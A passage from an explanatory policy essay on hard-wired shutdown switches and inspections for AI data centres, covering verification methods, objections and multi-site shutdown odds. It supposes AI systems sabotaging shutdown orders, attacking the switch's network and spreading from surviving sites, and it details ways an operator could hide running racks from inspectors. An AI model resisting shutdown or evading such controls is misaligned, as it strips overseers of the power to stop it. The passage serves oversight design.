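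In California, an independent organisation would carry out ongoing checks of the switch. The state has until 1 May 2027 to publish its application procedures for such organisations, so probably none could certify a switch before then. The checks would be more useful if they included an unannounced test on live equipment, since a test that the developer has prepared for shows only that the switch can work.

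### Proving that a data centre is unplugged

An owner might report that it had shut down a site while part of it was still running. The problem is harder between countries, because each would worry that the other was secretly carrying on. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out the technical measures governments would need for a coordinated halt. MIRI is a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. A draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published later that year would move clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared, monitored sites. A single NVL72 rack is well above that limit.

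*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts possible checks by how much cooperation they need. A country can monitor another's energy use from a distance, but it needs permission to inspect a data centre. Checks built into the chips require rules about the hardware.

Checking that a hall is off is much easier than working out what a running hall is computing. An inspector can confirm that a rack is off with a voltage tester, but may need access to the owner's software and secrets to find out whether it is training a forbidden model.

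Inspectors would watch staff disconnect the grid, generators and batteries, then test the busways to confirm that the power was off. They would padlock the breakers and attach numbered seals that would reveal tampering. Nuclear inspectors similarly use seals and cameras to monitor stored material. A current sensor on each feeder could send an alert within seconds if power came back, whereas a broken seal might go unnoticed until the next visit.

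Many sites can't shut off all their power, because AI racks share the building with ordinary computing. Suppose a site has 60 megawatts (MW) of ordinary computing that may stay on, and several AI halls that must stay off. If the ordinary load varies by 5%, the meter reading at the grid connection changes by 3 MW even when the AI halls are off. At 227 kilowatts each, 13 Vera Rubin racks with a total of 936 GPUs could run within that margin.

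Measuring each hall separately removes most of the difficulty. An AI hall that is off might use 50 kilowatts for lighting, alarms and security, so one running rack would raise the reading more than fivefold. The method works only if the hall has its own feeders, and an owner could defeat it by running a cable from the hall next door. Inspectors would have to look for such cables and also measure the neighbouring halls.

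If AI and ordinary racks stand in the same row, feeder readings alone can't confirm that the AI racks are off. Staff could remove the plug-in boxes that connect the AI racks to the busway, leaving visible gaps that inspectors could seal. The other tenants would keep their power. They might object to inspectors walking among their machines, but the inspectors wouldn't need access to anything the machines were processing.

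Unplugging the GPUs also leaves the model's weights in storage, perhaps in a part of the building that still has power. Someone could copy them over the network to a site that no inspector knew about. Inspectors would therefore have to verify that the storage is turned off or disconnected from the network. Sealing the AI racks would not stop small models, because they can run on ordinary servers.

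### The case for a built-in switch

A hall could have an EPO with a wider purpose, a hard-wired switch that opens every breaker feeding its racks and disconnects any batteries downstream of those breakers. The clearest argument for such a switch is the first incident listed in the House bill, an AI system that sabotages an instruction to shut it down. The bill requires only the technical ability to stop the model, which a company could meet with software. An AI system of this kind would have interfered with that software, but a switch with its own wiring would still work.

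Wired shutdown equipment would be much faster than sending a crew to open breakers by hand. Installing the wiring during construction should cost little compared with racks worth millions of dollars each, and adding it later might require taking a working hall out of service.

Refineries and chemical plants have emergency systems that halt a process when conditions become dangerous, as Feldgoise and colleagues note. Those systems respond to measurements such as pressure or temperature, but no instrument measures loss of control over an AI system. A person would have to decide when to cut the power, so the switch needs a procedure for its use. Supporters also say that good controls help the industry. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares them to brakes, which he calls "the reason cars go fast".

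### Objections and replies

Someone will eventually press the switch by mistake, as probably happened at New York's subway control centre in 2021. Requiring two people would make this unlikely. They could turn keys a few metres apart within five seconds of each other, a common arrangement for dangerous equipment. The fire EPO, if there is one, should stay separate so that one person can cut the power when someone is being electrocuted. However, if one member of a three-person night shift is ill and another is at lunch, the third could not trigger the two-key shutdown alone.

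Requiring two keys also helps against a disgruntled employee, but not against a government that misuses its power. A minister might want to silence a news site whose servers share a building with an AI company. Sobel's clause partly addresses this through the report to Parliament and the role of the High Court, though both come after the shutdown. Kennedy avoids the problem by leaving the decision to the developer, but this gives up the main benefit of a legal power, the ability to stop a company that refuses.

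Rand Paul objected that the requirement was too broad, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. A rule requiring physical shutdown equipment can avoid this by applying only to halls above a certain power, whatever software they run. The House bill also sets thresholds for revenue and computing cost. A hospital's prescription software would fall below all of these thresholds unless it relied on a large model in a covered hall, in which case shutting down the model would stop the software too.

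For a shared site, the hardest objection to answer is the harm to other customers. Zones with their own switches, like those OVH was planning, would reduce this harm, especially if the operator kept an up-to-date list of the tenants that provide essential services. The British clause would let a minister stop particular AI systems instead of the whole data centre, but it doesn't require the operator to build the site in a way that allows this. It does provide for guidance to planning authorities on using their powers to support the rules, and those authorities could perhaps ask for separate zones before approving a new site. Even with separate zones, a cloud company that moves jobs between halls would need to keep the suspect system from moving to another hall.

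A system may also be running at many sites. If it is on 20, and each has a 95% chance of shutting down on time, the chance that all of them do is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

Raising each site's chance of shutting down to 99% brings the chance that all 20 shut down to about 82%. This assumes that failures at different sites are unrelated, and a flaw in a shared design would make things worse. The reply is that drills matter more as the number of sites grows, and that stopping 19 of 20 would still greatly reduce the computing available to the system. Stopping 19 wouldn't be enough if the system could spread again from the last site.

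A switch that let a government turn off every AI hall in the country from one control room would attract attackers. A hostile state would try to get into that room's network, and an AI system might also try, in order to disable the switch. It is safer to keep the last step off the network. Officials would send an authenticated order over a secure channel, staff at each site would confirm it by a second route, and two of them would turn keys to cut the power. An attacker who broke into the channel could then send false orders or block real ones but couldn't cut the power directly.

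This arrangement adds some minutes of delay and depends on staff who might refuse. If an owner is likely to resist, the government could station its own people at the largest sites or keep a second, remote switch at the utility's substation, though the switch would cut only the grid supply.
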